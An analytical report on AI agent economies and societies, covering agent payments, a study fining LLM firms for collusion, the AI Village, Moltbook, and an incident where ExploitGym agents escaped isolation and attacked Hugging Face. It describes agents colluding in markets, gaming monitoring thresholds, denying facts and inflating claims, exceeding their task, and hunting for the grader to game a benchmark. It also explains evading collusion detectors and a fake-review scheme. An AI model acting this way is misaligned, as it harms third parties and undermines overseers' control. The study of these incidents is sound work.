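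Fake reviews are a bigger problem. A review can include proof of an x402 payment, but a seller can pay itself. Suppose 20 real customers give a seller an average score of 40. The seller then sets up 1,000 wallets and has each one buy a 30-cent file and give a score of 100, which raises the average to 98.8. The seller gets the $300 back, so if each transfer costs a tenth of a cent, the scheme costs a dollar plus the fees for posting the reviews.

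The draft acknowledges this danger and suggests counting only reviewers the reader trusts, so somebody still has to judge the reviewers. The registries may also list few of the participants. Hodge reports that most participants do not declare who owns their agents.

### What Mastercard adds

In June 2026 Mastercard (2026) launched Agent Pay for Machines, a service for frequent, tiny payments between agents. It gives each agent a credential, enforces spending limits set by the agent's organisation, connects buyers with sellers and settles payments through cards, bank accounts or stablecoins. In Mastercard's example, a florist tells an agent to put a new shop online, and the agent buys a domain name, hosting, images and checkout pages within a fixed budget.

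Much of this overlaps with the open systems. Roberts (2026), in *AI agents are shopping like never before*, reports that Mastercard built its tool on x402 and that Coinbase is among the more than 30 launch partners. The main addition is a settlement guarantee from a company that merchants already deal with. The guarantee ensures that a hosting company gets paid but doesn't protect the florist from bad hosting, and Mastercard announced no new refund procedure.

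### The economics of 30 cents

Suppose a card processor charges 30 cents plus 2.9% of each sale. The fee on a 30-cent file is 30.9 cents, so the data company loses almost a cent before its other costs. The fee on the four-dollar purchase from the first example would be 42 cents, about a tenth of the price. Coinbase puts the cost of an x402 settlement at less than a cent, according to Webeconomia's *Pagamenti agentici* (2026). If a settlement costs a tenth of a cent, the data company keeps 29.9 cents from the sale of the file.

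Cards can handle small purchases if the buyer pays for many at once. The consultancy could buy $30 of credit, enough for 100 files, and pay a card fee of $1.17, or about 1.2 cents a file. This works well with a regular supplier, but if the worker needs one file from each of 100 suppliers, the card fees total $30.87, compared with 10 cents in blockchain fees. Blockchain payments are therefore most useful to agents that buy from many sellers they may never use again.

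Even a fee of a tenth of a cent is too much for the smallest payments, since it is ten times the price of a call that costs a hundredth of a cent. Some facilitators therefore combine many signed payments into one transfer. If they combine 1,000 such calls, the same fee is 1% of the 10-cent total.

### How much agents really buy

In April 2026 Coinbase opened Agentic.market, a directory of services for agents, and announced that x402 had handled 165 million transactions worth $50 million, an average of about 30 cents each. The Block's *Coinbase-incubated x402 protocol unveils app-store for AI bots* repeated those figures and put the number of live agents at 69,000. PYMNTS's *Coinbase Opens Services Marketplace for Agentic Commerce* reported 480,000 transacting agents but only 165,000 transactions. The transaction count must be a misprint, because it is too low for most of those agents to have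 made even one.

Visa and the data firm Artemis published a much lower figure in July, using data up to April 21, after removing the tests and wash trades they could identify. In a wash trade, the buyer and seller are the same party, or the money returns to the buyer.

| Count | Covers x402 from May 2025 to | Payments | Value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coinbase | April 2026 | 165 million | $50 million | 30 cents |
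| Visa and Artemis, filtered | April 21, 2026 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | 14 cents |
| Hodge, unfiltered | September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | 26 cents |
| Hodge, filtered | September 2026 | Not reported | $25.6 million | Not reported |

If Coinbase and Artemis started from similar data, the filter removed a third of the payments and 70% of the money. Visa describes the average payment as a fraction of a cent, which contradicts its own totals. Most payments are small, but a minority of larger ones raises the average. The analysis firm Chainalysis found that more than 87% of x402 payments on Base, the blockchain most used for them, were between 0.01 and 10 cents, according to BTC-ECHO's *USDC im Aufwind?*.

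Filtering out artificial transactions takes a good deal of judgement. Four Pillars reports that Artemis classed an average of 64% of transactions as artificial between November 2025 and February 2026, and 90% on one day. Artemis keeps the details of its method secret so that cheats cannot evade it, but this also prevents outsiders from checking it. Hodge's published method removes addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. The last rule would also remove honest sellers with few customers, such as a data company with nine.

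Real purchases may also come from simple scripts. A script that buys a file every morning leaves the same record on the blockchain as an agent that decided to buy it. Hodge's looser test for an agent required payments that averaged less than a dollar and varied in amount. The stricter test also required activity over several months, and either a public registration or purchases from more than one seller. Over 16 months, about $1.9 million in payments met the looser test and about $150,000 met the stricter one. Both tests would miss an agent that buys the same 30-cent file every day, so agents' true share could be higher.

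Growth is also hard to establish. Hodge's unfiltered total for September is barely above Coinbase's for April, although the two may not cover the same payments. In May, Bitcoinist's *Coinbase's Base Unveils New Infrastructure For AI-Controlled Crypto Wallets* reported only $1.1 million over the previous 30 days. Much of the money in late 2025 came from speculation, including what looked like the minting of joke cryptocurrencies. But Chainalysis found that 89% of wallets first funded in the second quarter of 2026 received more money within 30 days, up from 71% of those first funded in the third quarter of 2025. That suggests more regular use, though not necessarily by agents, since wallets used by scripts also need refilling.

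Payment counts can also be lower than the number of purchases. Dune's *Agentic payments*, a public dataset, counts each blockchain settlement as one payment, so 1,000 purchases settled together count as one.

### Who bears the cost of failed work

Coinbase's *How it works* lists three ways to charge through x402: a fixed price, a charge for actual use up to a maximum, and many payments settled together. Most sellers charge per call, and some charge agents more than other customers. A service could also charge by subscription or by result, and the choice determines who loses money when the work fails.

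Suppose each file costs the data company 10 cents to produce, and one in five is unusable.

| Pricing | Example price | What happens when a file is unusable |
|---|---|---|
| Per call | 30 cents for every file | The buyer has paid for it and must pay again for another |
| Subscription | $30 a month | The buyer can request another at no extra charge, but the seller pays to produce it |
| By result | 37.5 cents for every usable file | The seller gets nothing and has lost its 10 cents |

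At this failure rate, paying per call and paying by result cost the buyer the same, since 30 cents divided by 0.8 is 37.5 cents per good file. If half the files become unusable, a buyer paying per call pays 60 cents for each good one, while a buyer paying by result still pays 37.5. The seller's cost per good file rises from 12.5 cents to 20, so payment by result gives it a stronger reason to fix the fault. A subscription is cheaper than paying per call once the buyer needs more than 100 files a month, but if the service stops working on the second day, the buyer has already paid for the rest of the month.

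Payment by result also needs someone other than the buyer to decide whether the result is good, because the buyer can save money by rejecting sound work. A developer in the online discussion of *ERC-8004* describes one solution, a system called AgentChain. The buyer places its payment in escrow (out of both parties' reach), and the worker puts up a deposit. After the worker delivers, anyone watching can challenge the result. The system then narrows the disagreement to a single step of the computation and checks that step, and the loser forfeits its deposit.

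This suits calculations that give the same answer every time. It would not settle an argument over whether a market report is well written.

### What a valid payment does not prove

A valid mandate and a receipt don't show that the file was useful to the consultancy. As with AgentCity's contracts, a file that meets the written conditions passes even if its prices handle tax incorrectly.

The agent drafts the mandates based on its understanding of what its principal wants. If it misunderstands, the manager has to spot the mistake in the draft on the approval screen. A prompt injection could also cause the worker to buy fifty useless files, each within the price limit. AP2 treats the agent as a possible attacker and makes it hard to alter an order unnoticed, but it doesn't check whether the purchase makes sense.

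Recovering the money is harder still. Card payments have an established dispute process, but money sent in a completed stablecoin transfer normally comes back only if the recipient returns it. Visa acknowledges that there is no settled way to reverse a payment that has passed through a chain of agents. AP2's mandates and receipts can serve as evidence in a dispute, but the specification leaves the dispute procedure to others. Any procedure that involves people costs too much for a 30-cent file, since one minute of an employee's time at $30 an hour costs 50 cents. The consultancy's practical remedy is therefore to leave a bad review and find another seller.

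## Stopping agents from colluding in a market

Being able to switch sellers protects a buyer only if the sellers compete. Language-model agents that run rival firms can divide a market between them without being told to. In January 2026 Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested two remedies. A written ban made little difference, while a system of warnings and fines cut the share of runs with severe signs of collusion from 50% to 5.6%. The fines changed the firms' behaviour, but it is less clear that customers benefited, because the study's measure can miss firms that raise prices together.

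### Why rivals gain by producing less

In 1838 the economist Antoine Augustin Cournot described competition between firms that choose how much to produce, with the market setting the price. Suppose two firms sell the same good, each unit costs $10 to make, and the price in dollars is 100 − *Q*, where *Q* is their total output. If one firm makes 30 units, the other's profit from making *q* units is (60 − *q*) × *q*, which is highest when *q* is also 30. Neither firm can then raise its profit by changing only its own output. Together they sell 60 units at $40 each, and each firm makes a profit of $900.

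If both firms cut their output to 22.5 units, the price rises to $55 and each earns $1,012.50, which is $112.50 more than before. Customers lose $787.50, counting both the higher price and the units they no longer buy, while the firms together gain $225.

This arrangement is fragile if the firms compete only once. A firm that secretly makes 33.75 units earns about $1,139 and leaves its partner with about $759. If they compete every round, each can punish the other's cheating by producing much more in later rounds, so the arrangement can last. They don't need to talk, because each can see what the other produced.

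A fine removes the gain from colluding only if

probability of detection × fine > 112.50.

The fine must exceed $450 if the chance of detection is 25%, and $1,125 if it is 10%. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues use the same condition, but also count the earnings a firm loses while suspended from the market.

### A market with two products

The experiment copies a market that Lin and colleagues built in 2024. Two firms each make up to 100 units a round, divided between products A and B. The agents running the firms see recent prices, quantities and profits, and keep notes on their plans, but cannot message each other. They are told to maximise long-run profit.

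Lin and colleagues saw the clearest collusion when one firm could make product A for $40 a unit and product B for $50, and its rival had the opposite costs. In their setup, the price of each product is 100 − *Q*/2, where *Q* is the number of units the two firms make in total. Competing firms would each make about 47 units of their cheaper product and 27 of the other, and earn about $1,444 a round. If each left its costlier product to the rival, it could make 60 units of the cheaper one as a monopolist and earn $1,800. The price of each product would rise from about $63 to $70.

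Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues looked for this kind of market division with two measures:

- **Concentration** is the sum of the squared market shares for a product. In the example, competing firms have shares of 64% and 36%, which gives 0.54. A monopoly gives 1.
- **Specialisation** is how unevenly a firm divides its output between the products (the standard deviation divided by the mean). It is 0.27 for the competing firms and 1 for a firm that makes only one product.

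They compared each measure with its value under competition and rated every run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). A run was rated severe if, for example, specialisation was more than 150% above the competitive level or concentration was more than 80% above it. The complete division of the market in the example exceeds both limits.

The firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three pairings used the same model for both firms and three mixed two models. Each pairing had 15 runs under each of three conditions, making 90 runs per condition:

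- With no governance, the agents simply pursued profit.
- With a written ban, the prompt prohibited collusion, market division and holding back output to raise prices.
- With a governance graph, software monitored the market and penalised firms.

### From signal to fine and back

A governance graph is a public, machine-readable map of permitted states, violations, sanctions and ways back to good standing. Here a firm could be in good standing, warned, fined, suspended or on its way back. The process worked as follows:

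1. A program called the Oracle checked public market data for four signals: firms changing output in the same direction at once, firms keeping their outputs unusually similar, high concentration and strong specialisation. It used fixed thresholds and no language model.
2. When the data crossed the thresholds, the Oracle opened a case. A published procedure then requested a change in the firm's state, beginning with a warning.
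3. A second program, the Controller, checked that the graph allowed the change and carried it out.
4. If the signs persisted, the Controller took 35% of the firm's profit for the round, then 75%, then 100%, with a minimum of $200. The last step was suspension, for example five rounds without production.
5. Warnings and suspensions expired after a set time. A fined firm could earn a credit with two clean rounds and use it to lower its penalty.

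The software recorded every case, penalty and recovery in a log, where it could add entries but not change existing ones. Each entry included a digital fingerprint of the rules in force, so an auditor could check whether a fine followed from those rules.

The agents also received a notice every round. In the fifth round of one run, a firm was under review and had completed one clean round, but needed one more for relief. The notice advised it to diversify across products and added that its rival was also under review.

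Apart from suspension, the system used enforcement rather than regimentation, so a firm could still choose to specialise but might be penalised for it.

### What the fines achieved

| Result | No governance | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe signs of collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe signs | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average rating, 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
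| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The average rating fell in all six pairings under the governance graph. The written ban had no reliable effect. It lowered the rating for two Grok firms from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised it for two GPT-5 Mini firms from 2.93 to 3.60.

The threat of a fine was rarely enough by itself to deter firms. Software warned or penalised at least one firm in 81 of the 90 governed runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. The first example shows why small fines might fail. A 35% fine would cost a colluding firm $354, which deters it only if the chance of detection is above 32%. With a 100% fine, that chance only has to be above 11%.

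Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that written prohibitions do not reliably stop agents from breaking them when doing so is profitable. Abdullah X's experiment provides evidence against this, since planners with a detailed written rule never tried to send the confidential file to the wrong organisation.

The two rules covered different kinds of behaviour. Sending a file is a single act that an agent can recognise, and the detailed rule told the planner what to do instead. A market division develops over many rounds, and an agent whose firm makes more of its cheaper product may not recognise this as collusion. The instruction that banned collusion also told each agent to maximise its own firm's profit, which worked against the ban.

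Besides facing fines, the governed firms received a notice each round with their status and specific advice. No group of firms got the same notices without the fines. The team also tuned the graph in pilot runs before fixing it for the final test, but describes no similar search for a better-worded ban. The result is good evidence that this particular institution outperformed this particular ban, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the fines.

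### How to collude without being noticed

The system fined firms for nearly the same things that the researchers then measured. Firms fined for specialising will probably specialise less, but they may still keep prices high, and the results include profits but not prices. The 16% fall in profits could be a sign of competition, but it could also come from the fines or from firms making more of a product that costs more to produce.

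The following calculations apply the study's rating to four possible outcomes in the two-product market.

| Outcome | Units of cheaper product, other product | Price | Profit per firm | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 46.7, 26.7 | $63.33 | $1,444 | No evidence |
| Both firms cut all output by 18% | 38.2, 21.8 | $70.00 | $1,582 | No evidence |
| Lopsided production | 80, 5 | $57.50 | $1,438 | Severe |
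| Complete division | 60, 0 | $70.00 | $1,800 | Severe |

In the second row, the firms charge customers the full monopoly price, but the rating doesn't detect this because market shares and specialisation stay the same. The signal for simultaneous changes might detect a sudden cut, but the firms could make the cut gradually.

The third row shows the opposite mistake. Lin and colleagues' agents often settled at roughly 80 units of one product and 5 of the other, which gives customers a lower price than ordinary competition does, so some of the "severe collusion" in these experiments may have been harmless to customers. Checking prices and total output as well as market shares would help distinguish harmful cases from harmless ones.

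Publishing the thresholds makes them easier to avoid. To qualify for relief, firms had to reduce concentration to 0.65, which still lets one firm hold 77% of a product. Another of Abdullah X's experiments showed a small effect of this kind. Four agents requested shares of 100 units of computing power, and software capped each request at 30. Among agents that needed less than 30, telling them the cap raised the number of requests for exactly 30 from 0 to 7 out of 256. When their goal was everyone's welfare, the number rose from 2 to 16. Telling them to request only what they needed brought it back to zero.

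Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds. They also propose training agents on the institution's cases and sanctions, which might teach them to compete but could equally teach them which forms of collusion the Oracle misses.

### Fining the innocent

Two honest firms with the same costs will produce the same amount, and both will cut output when their costs rise, so two of the Oracle's four signals could flag them as a cartel.

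False accusations also weaken deterrence. If software sometimes fines honest firms, only the *extra* risk from colluding discourages it. Suppose colluding firms have a 25% chance of being fined and honest firms have a 5% chance. The fine must then exceed $112.50/0.20, or $562.50, instead of $450, and an honest firm loses about $28 a round on average. If both kinds of firm face the same risk, no fine of any size will deter collusion.

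Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues chose thresholds to avoid accusing honest firms, even if that meant missing some early collusion. But they had no independent record of which firms were colluding, so they could not measure how many of the 427 fines were mistakes.

*Where Reliability Lives* (Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden, 2026) simulates a mining settlement where saboteurs cut the mine's supports at night and a tribunal later decides who or what caused each collapse. The simulation kept a true record of every event, so the tribunal's mistakes could be counted. One comparison changed only whether the evidence included the previous reading for each warning sign. With that history, examiners could tell a sudden alarm from an old one and knew when to look closely for tool marks. Across 107 cases, false accusations fell from 44 to 4, and correct verdicts rose from 35 to 75. The other 28 cases remained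 unexplained with or without the history, so the tribunal did not improve by becoming more cautious.

Poor evidence was most dangerous when the tribunal also relied on inhabitants' beliefs. When nobody could read the tool marks, the tribunal blamed an innocent party in 60 of 102 cases if it had access to those beliefs, and left all 102 unexplained if it did not. Beliefs were useful when they came from someone who had seen the crime. Adding one truthful eyewitness let the tribunal name the right saboteur in 16 cases where it had named none.

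When the researchers gradually removed the history of the warning signs, false accusations rose about tenfold while the number of verdicts stayed the same. A market regulator could likewise keep issuing a steady number of fines while the fines became far less accurate.

### Who writes the rules

The governance graph limits the Controller to the penalties it lists, but it doesn't limit the people who write it. In the experiment, the researchers set the thresholds and fines. In a real market, a dominant firm might persuade whoever writes the rules to raise the limit for relief from 0.65 to 0.90, which would let the firm hold about 95% of the market for a product. The Controller would then apply the new limit. Anyone checking the fingerprint in the log could tell that the rules had changed, but not that the change was unfair.

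An operator that keeps the fines has a reason to accuse more firms. The same kind of temptation led to corruption among agents in simulated governments. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues leave to future research how to change the rules safely and how to separate powers among those who run them.

Ostrom's principle that people should help write the rules that bind them is less useful for preventing collusion than for managing a shared pasture. The herders who wrote the rules at Törbel also suffered if the pasture failed. Two firms that write their own competition rules would gain by allowing collusion, and the customers who would pay the higher prices have no agent in this market.

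### Does it matter what the agents are like?

In a companion theoretical paper, also titled *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue that training alone cannot guarantee good behaviour. A model may pursue goals its developer did not intend or ignore safety rules that get in the way, and agents that behave well individually may drift into collusion when they interact. They therefore propose designing agents' surroundings so that obeying the rules is in the agents' interest. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues accordingly treat the agents in their market as black boxes.

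The second half of Marsden and colleagues' study tests how far an institution can work regardless of its members. Inhabitants had jobs such as hauling ore, and software checked each action they attempted against the state of the world. The researchers disabled parts of the inhabitants' minds, restarted them halfway through a task, and replaced them with a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. They also gave some inhabitants information about a load of ore that didn't exist.

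Agents that trusted the false report made around 900 useless attempts per run to act on it, while those that distrusted its source made none. The software rejected all 5,455 attempts that reached it. It never accepted the same work twice, and restarted agents recovered their duties from the public record.

This strongly supports regimentation, because the software made invalid acts impossible whatever the inhabitants believed. It provides little evidence about fines, which depend on how agents respond to them. The guarantee that the software would reject false claims also went untested, because the language model claimed to have completed a duty 2,581 times and was right every time. And as Marsden and colleagues acknowledge, no agent had anything to gain by getting around the institution, whereas a firm that avoids the Oracle's signals can earn $1,582 instead of $1,444.

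An older experiment shows how much the outcome depends on the agents themselves when no action is blocked and no one is fined. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which agents share a resource such as the fish in a lake. The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish, and whatever remains after each month's catch doubles, up to that limit. Five fishers can therefore take 10 tons each every month indefinitely. If they take more than 50 tons in total from a full lake, the stock shrinks, and below 5 tons it collapses. The agents chose their catches privately, saw the results and then talked.

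Under identical rules, most of the models tested exhausted the resource within a month or two. The best, GPT-4o, kept it going for the full year in 53% of runs. Adding a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit reduced that to 33%. These models are long out of date, but why they failed is still instructive. Many agents failed to foresee how their choices would affect the group. Reminding them how much everyone could take before the stock began to shrink extended survival by an average of four months, without any penalty. Among the better models, stopping the agents from talking increased overuse by 22%.

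The same skills could help a cartel. Firms that agree to produce less restrain themselves for the good of their group, just as fishers do when they agree to catch less to preserve the lake. But the firms' restraint raises the price for their customers, who are outside the group.

### The case for agents that want to cooperate

Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, argue that incentives will always leave some cooperation out of reach, because no contract can distinguish every situation that matters. A contract between two firms can forbid either from abandoning a joint software project, for example, but may be unable to tell high effort from low. The researchers' remedy is to build agents that care about others. In their model, an agent maximises

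*V* = *u* + λ*W*,

where *u* is its own payoff, *W* is the sum of all the agents' payoffs and λ is how much weight it gives to that sum. A selfish agent has λ = 0.

In the four-member team from the discussion of shirking, effort lowers a member's own payoff by 1.5 but raises the team's total by 6. A selfish member shirks, but one with λ above 0.25 works even if nobody can observe its effort, because 6λ is then greater than 1.5.

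Huang and colleagues prove that when contracts are too coarse, selfish agents fall short of the best total payoff under any mechanism the contracts allow. The result is weaker than it sounds because the proof assumes that, in some situations, none of these mechanisms makes the best outcome stable for selfish agents, and the loss follows almost immediately from that assumption. The result's practical importance depends on how often the assumption holds. The researchers acknowledge that it fails if a contract can cover everything relevant or attach unlimited payments to the right result.

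They also tested the idea with language models in GovSim and in standard social dilemmas. They report that prosocial agents earned more in total and preserved resources better than selfish ones, with every model and type of contract they tried. Contracts helped too, but the ones the models wrote were well short of the best possible.

In Cournot's market, however, caring about the other agents hurts customers. If *W* covers only the two firms, raising λ from 0 to 1 lowers each firm's output from 30 to about 25.7 and raises the price from $40 to about $48.60. If *W* also includes what customers gain, each firm's output rises to 36 and the price falls to $28. A cooperative disposition therefore helps only if it extends beyond the other agents in the market to the people the agents' decisions affect.

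Telling agents to pursue the common good can also lead to poor coordination. When Abdullah X told GPT-4.1 Mini agents to maximise everyone's welfare instead of their own payoff, the efficiency of their uncapped requests for computing power fell from 0.997 to 0.825. Some agents had asked for enough to cover the whole group's needs. Abdullah X noticed this only after the main analysis and treats it as a hypothesis for another experiment.

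A market also cannot count on its members to cooperate. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* reports that recent models consistently chose the selfish option in dilemmas they faced only once. It also notes that prompting or training models to cooperate helps only where developers and users choose to do so. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques et al., 2026) attributes the problem to developing systems as if the world were a fixed source of feedback, even though other agents respond to what a deployed system does.

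Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *You Only Align Once* that a single trained agent could spread cooperative behaviour to untrained ones through conversation in a repeated team dilemma. But Huang and colleagues point out that a selfish agent can exploit a cooperative one, so they call for ways to certify that an agent is cooperative before others deal with it. Certification would again require an institution that the agents could trust.

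## Agent societies that nobody designed

Agents can develop roles and rules that nobody planned. The clearest case is from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a shared message board. Within three days they had coordinators and a system of vetoes, and were jointly attacking another company. Two earlier groups, the AI Village and the social network Moltbook, worked in public and achieved much less together. In the Village and on OpenAI's board, false beliefs spread as easily as useful discoveries. The people who could have stepped in either acted late or found that the agents didn't believe them.

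### Shared goals in the AI Village

AI Digest, a research initiative that tracks what AI systems can do, runs the Village as a long experiment. It began with four agents working two hours a day and now has 27 agents from several developers working eight hours a day. Each agent has its own computer and memory file, and they all share a group chat and documents. The agents work on each goal for one to three weeks. Past goals include reducing global poverty and opening online shops.

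Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* is an outside observer's account of the Village. In one episode, the agents had to find a use for their ability to ask people to carry out physical tasks. Claude Opus 4 proposed an artwork visible from space, and Gemini 2.5 cut the idea down to a scavenger hunt. Other agents then added buried time capsules, environmental sensors and a story that would continue across continents, praising one another's ideas. OpenAI's o3 started on a flowchart and planned a dashboard. After five minutes the project was too big to carry out. The agents had divided up the work of adding to it without any of them taking on the job of deciding what to leave out.

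Deference caused a different failure in a group of agents building a computer game. Each agent secretly rolled a virtual die every morning, and any agent that rolled a one had to sabotage the code by hiding a reference to an egg in it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally announced in the group chat that it had rolled a one. When Opus 4.5 pointed this out, Sonnet denied it. Opus 4.6 then produced the logs with the time of the message, but Sonnet insisted that the others were confusing its private memory with the chat. Some agents couldn't find the message, and Opus 4.5 apologised for spreading unverified information. By evening the group had lost confidence in the logs, even though they were correct.

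The way agents remember makes such errors hard to undo. After 40 actions, an agent writes what it considers important into its memory file, and it shortens the file when it gets too long. In doing so, agents tend to keep their conclusions and drop the doubts attached to them. During the poverty project, the agents offered charities a web tool for checking who qualifies for benefits. Heifer International sent a polite and probably automated rejection. The agents recorded this as a sign of interest, then used it in their next messages to other organisations. By the end they were claiming that Heifer used the tool to check more than 100 million people. They could have corrected the claim by rereading the email, but they rarely go back to their records. They also write guides that newcomers never see and lists of lessons that they later have to learn again.

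The agents usually accept corrections from the people running the Village, but the group may reject a correction that contradicts what it remembers. The agents once spent a day looking for a document they had imagined. When people told them it didn't exist, the agents thought the people were trying to deceive them, because their logs showed a long search. In the sabotage game, the agents voted out a member named Claude Code after a technical failure. An administrator confirmed the next day that the failure was real, but the agents let the vote stand, and one wrote in its memory that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues".

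Kozobarich's essay is a selection of memorable episodes, so it can't show how common any of them is.

### Accounts and agents on Moltbook

Moltbook is a discussion site for AI agents, modelled on Reddit. The agents belong to many people, and no coordinator connects them. Many of the agents use OpenClaw, the agent program used in Kilo's benchmark runs.

Moltbook's size depends on what one counts. *Molt Dynamics*, a study by Yee and Sharma cited in *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026), covered more than 770,000 registered agents, of which only 90,704, about 12%, were active during the period studied. A data breach exposed 1.5 million access tokens, which agents' software uses to log in. That is almost twice the number of registered agents, perhaps because the two counts come from different dates.

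Yee and Sharma found that agents specialised in different roles, formed norms and sometimes tried to solve tasks together. These joint attempts succeeded 6.7% of the time. That rate is a snapshot, so it doesn't show whether the agents were getting better at cooperating. Li, in another study that Ruan cites, sorted the agents' activity into six themes, including identity and consciousness, economic activity, security and helping people.

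None of these figures separates what agents did on their own from what their owners told them to do. If an owner asks an agent to post about machine consciousness, the post looks the same as one the agent chose to write. If one person gives fifty accounts the same instruction, fifty similar posts can look like a norm. Someone with a stolen token could presumably post under an agent's name without using a language model. Researchers would need the owners' instructions as well as the posts to tell these cases apart. Without those instructions, Moltbook is weak evidence for norms that agents developed themselves.

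Harmful material can also spread through what agents share. OpenClaw agents can add new abilities from ClawHub, a public registry where anyone may publish. Ruan reports an attack that involved 1,184 malicious add-ons. An owner can switch off their own agent but cannot control the others.

Ruan tried to measure how much governance this network has. He started from the sociologist Talcott Parsons, who argued that every lasting society must secure resources, pursue common goals, hold its members together and preserve its values. Ruan divided these needs into 64 functions. He found evidence for at most 19% of them (about 12) and found nothing that coordinated them. The percentage depends on his yes-or-no judgements and on Parsons' theory being a good checklist for software, so the lack of coordination is the more useful finding.

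### A message board among isolated agents

On July 7, 2026, OpenAI restarted tests with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. The next day, an agent that was stuck left a request for help where other agents could find it.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what followed. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They studied the messages and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. Three hours after the first request, 53 agents had posted almost 1,200 messages. By July 13 about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in an attack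 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

A hierarchy formed quickly. About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget. The founder handed over its notes. The newcomer decided to delegate and issued hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted its assignments passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents METR picked at random, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. Some agents became recruiters who looked for volunteers, and others assigned agents to separate "lanes" of work during the attack.

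Few messages were orders, however. METR classed about 37,400 as information or ideas, 19,300 as questions or requests and only 3,800 as coordination. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hours, 25 gave an assignment or the division of labour as a reason, while 97 wanted information about the program that would score their work, or access to it, so a shared goal seems to have brought in more agents than obedience did.

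Nobody planned this society, but OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it trains some agents to delegate work and talk to each other. It believes that the unauthorised communication began as a generalisation from this training. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the same unreleased research model, which may be why they often understood each other's cryptic messages immediately.

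### Holds, vetoes and signatures

The agents invented rules for sharing work. They used "HOLD" to ask others to wait and "VETO" to block a proposal, and an "owner" had charge of a shared file or project. In one team, a file that only its owner was supposed to change disappeared, and the owner stopped answering. Another member had a copy but hesitated to break the rule. It looked up how long a colleague had waited in an earlier case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody vetoed. The owner later came back and thanked the member who had restored it.

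The rules depended on goodwill, and some agents ignored or abused them. One gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, heard nothing and went ahead. Another kept blocking its colleagues' work after they asked it to pause, and they could only complain on the board.

New practices spread when they solved a problem that many agents had. On July 9, an agent set up a personal mailbox that nobody used. About five hours later, a different agent, frustrated by the length of the main list, apparently had the same idea independently. Colleagues replied to this second mailbox, and other agents set up their own. On July 13, after an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began to sign important messages with cryptographic keys. At least 19 agents published keys and sent 429 signed messages, although one agent accepted a signature without checking it. Agents that found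 the board after July 13 also adopted the practice, so it outlasted many of the agents that started it. Unlike newcomers to the Village, who would have to look for a guide, newcomers to the board saw these conventions in the messages they were already reading.

### Giving up a task for the group

Some experiments were likely to make the agent that ran them fail its own task. Recruiters looked for agents that had almost used up their budgets and sometimes pressured them. When one agent that had promised to take part tried to delay by two hours, another told it that its result was already worthless, that the experiment would help hundreds and that it should keep its word. The first agent appears to have agreed, though METR could not confirm that it ran the experiment.

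METR saw no sign of free-riding among the agents, and few explicit trades of the kind Zhang and Shang observed. This behaviour fits Hadfield and Koh's suggestion that AI agents may lack the human motive to shirk. But many volunteers thought they had already ruined their own chances and so were giving up very little. The agents also all worked for one company, so their generosity is weak evidence of how agents would treat others whose principals have competing interests.

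The sacrifices were also pointless. The agents had found a way to produce the right answers without solving their tasks, but the benchmark's published paper had led them to believe that the scoring program would check their transcripts and reject answers obtained this way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about this check. OpenAI's version didn't include it, so the agents could have just submitted their answers.

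The same agents corrected other mistakes quickly. When their virtual machines restarted without warning, one agent blamed a shortage of memory. Others reported restarts with plenty of memory free, and the group dropped the theory. The belief about the scorer lasted because the agents had no easy way to test it. They could see restarts happen, but an agent that submitted an answer was shut down before it could tell the others its score.

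### Who refused

When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and over 90% of them joined in. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Another paused because it did not want to harm real systems. A different agent then wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. The agent that had paused treated this as permission, although the sender had no authority to give it.

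OpenAI also found agents that left. One wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical", and some took steps to stop the transfer of private data. Others objected to one tactic and accepted the rest. When one agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another agent, apparently the one whose discoveries had made the attack possible, vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person, and the first agent obeyed.

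No agent told a human, though METR's search found between three and six that considered it. Some decided that reporting wasn't their task or saw no way to do it, and others alerted the board instead. In Hirschman's terms, members could use both exit and voice, but their objections reached only the group. The few departures made little difference because hundreds of agents were still taking part.

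### When people noticed

People at OpenAI saw signs of the behaviour weeks before the attack. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date | What people saw or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an earlier message board |
| June 27 | After an alert, responders find ExploitGym agents using a board, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
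| July 5–6 | After an outage and another alert, OpenAI rebuilds the affected service, which erases the board |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes the tests |
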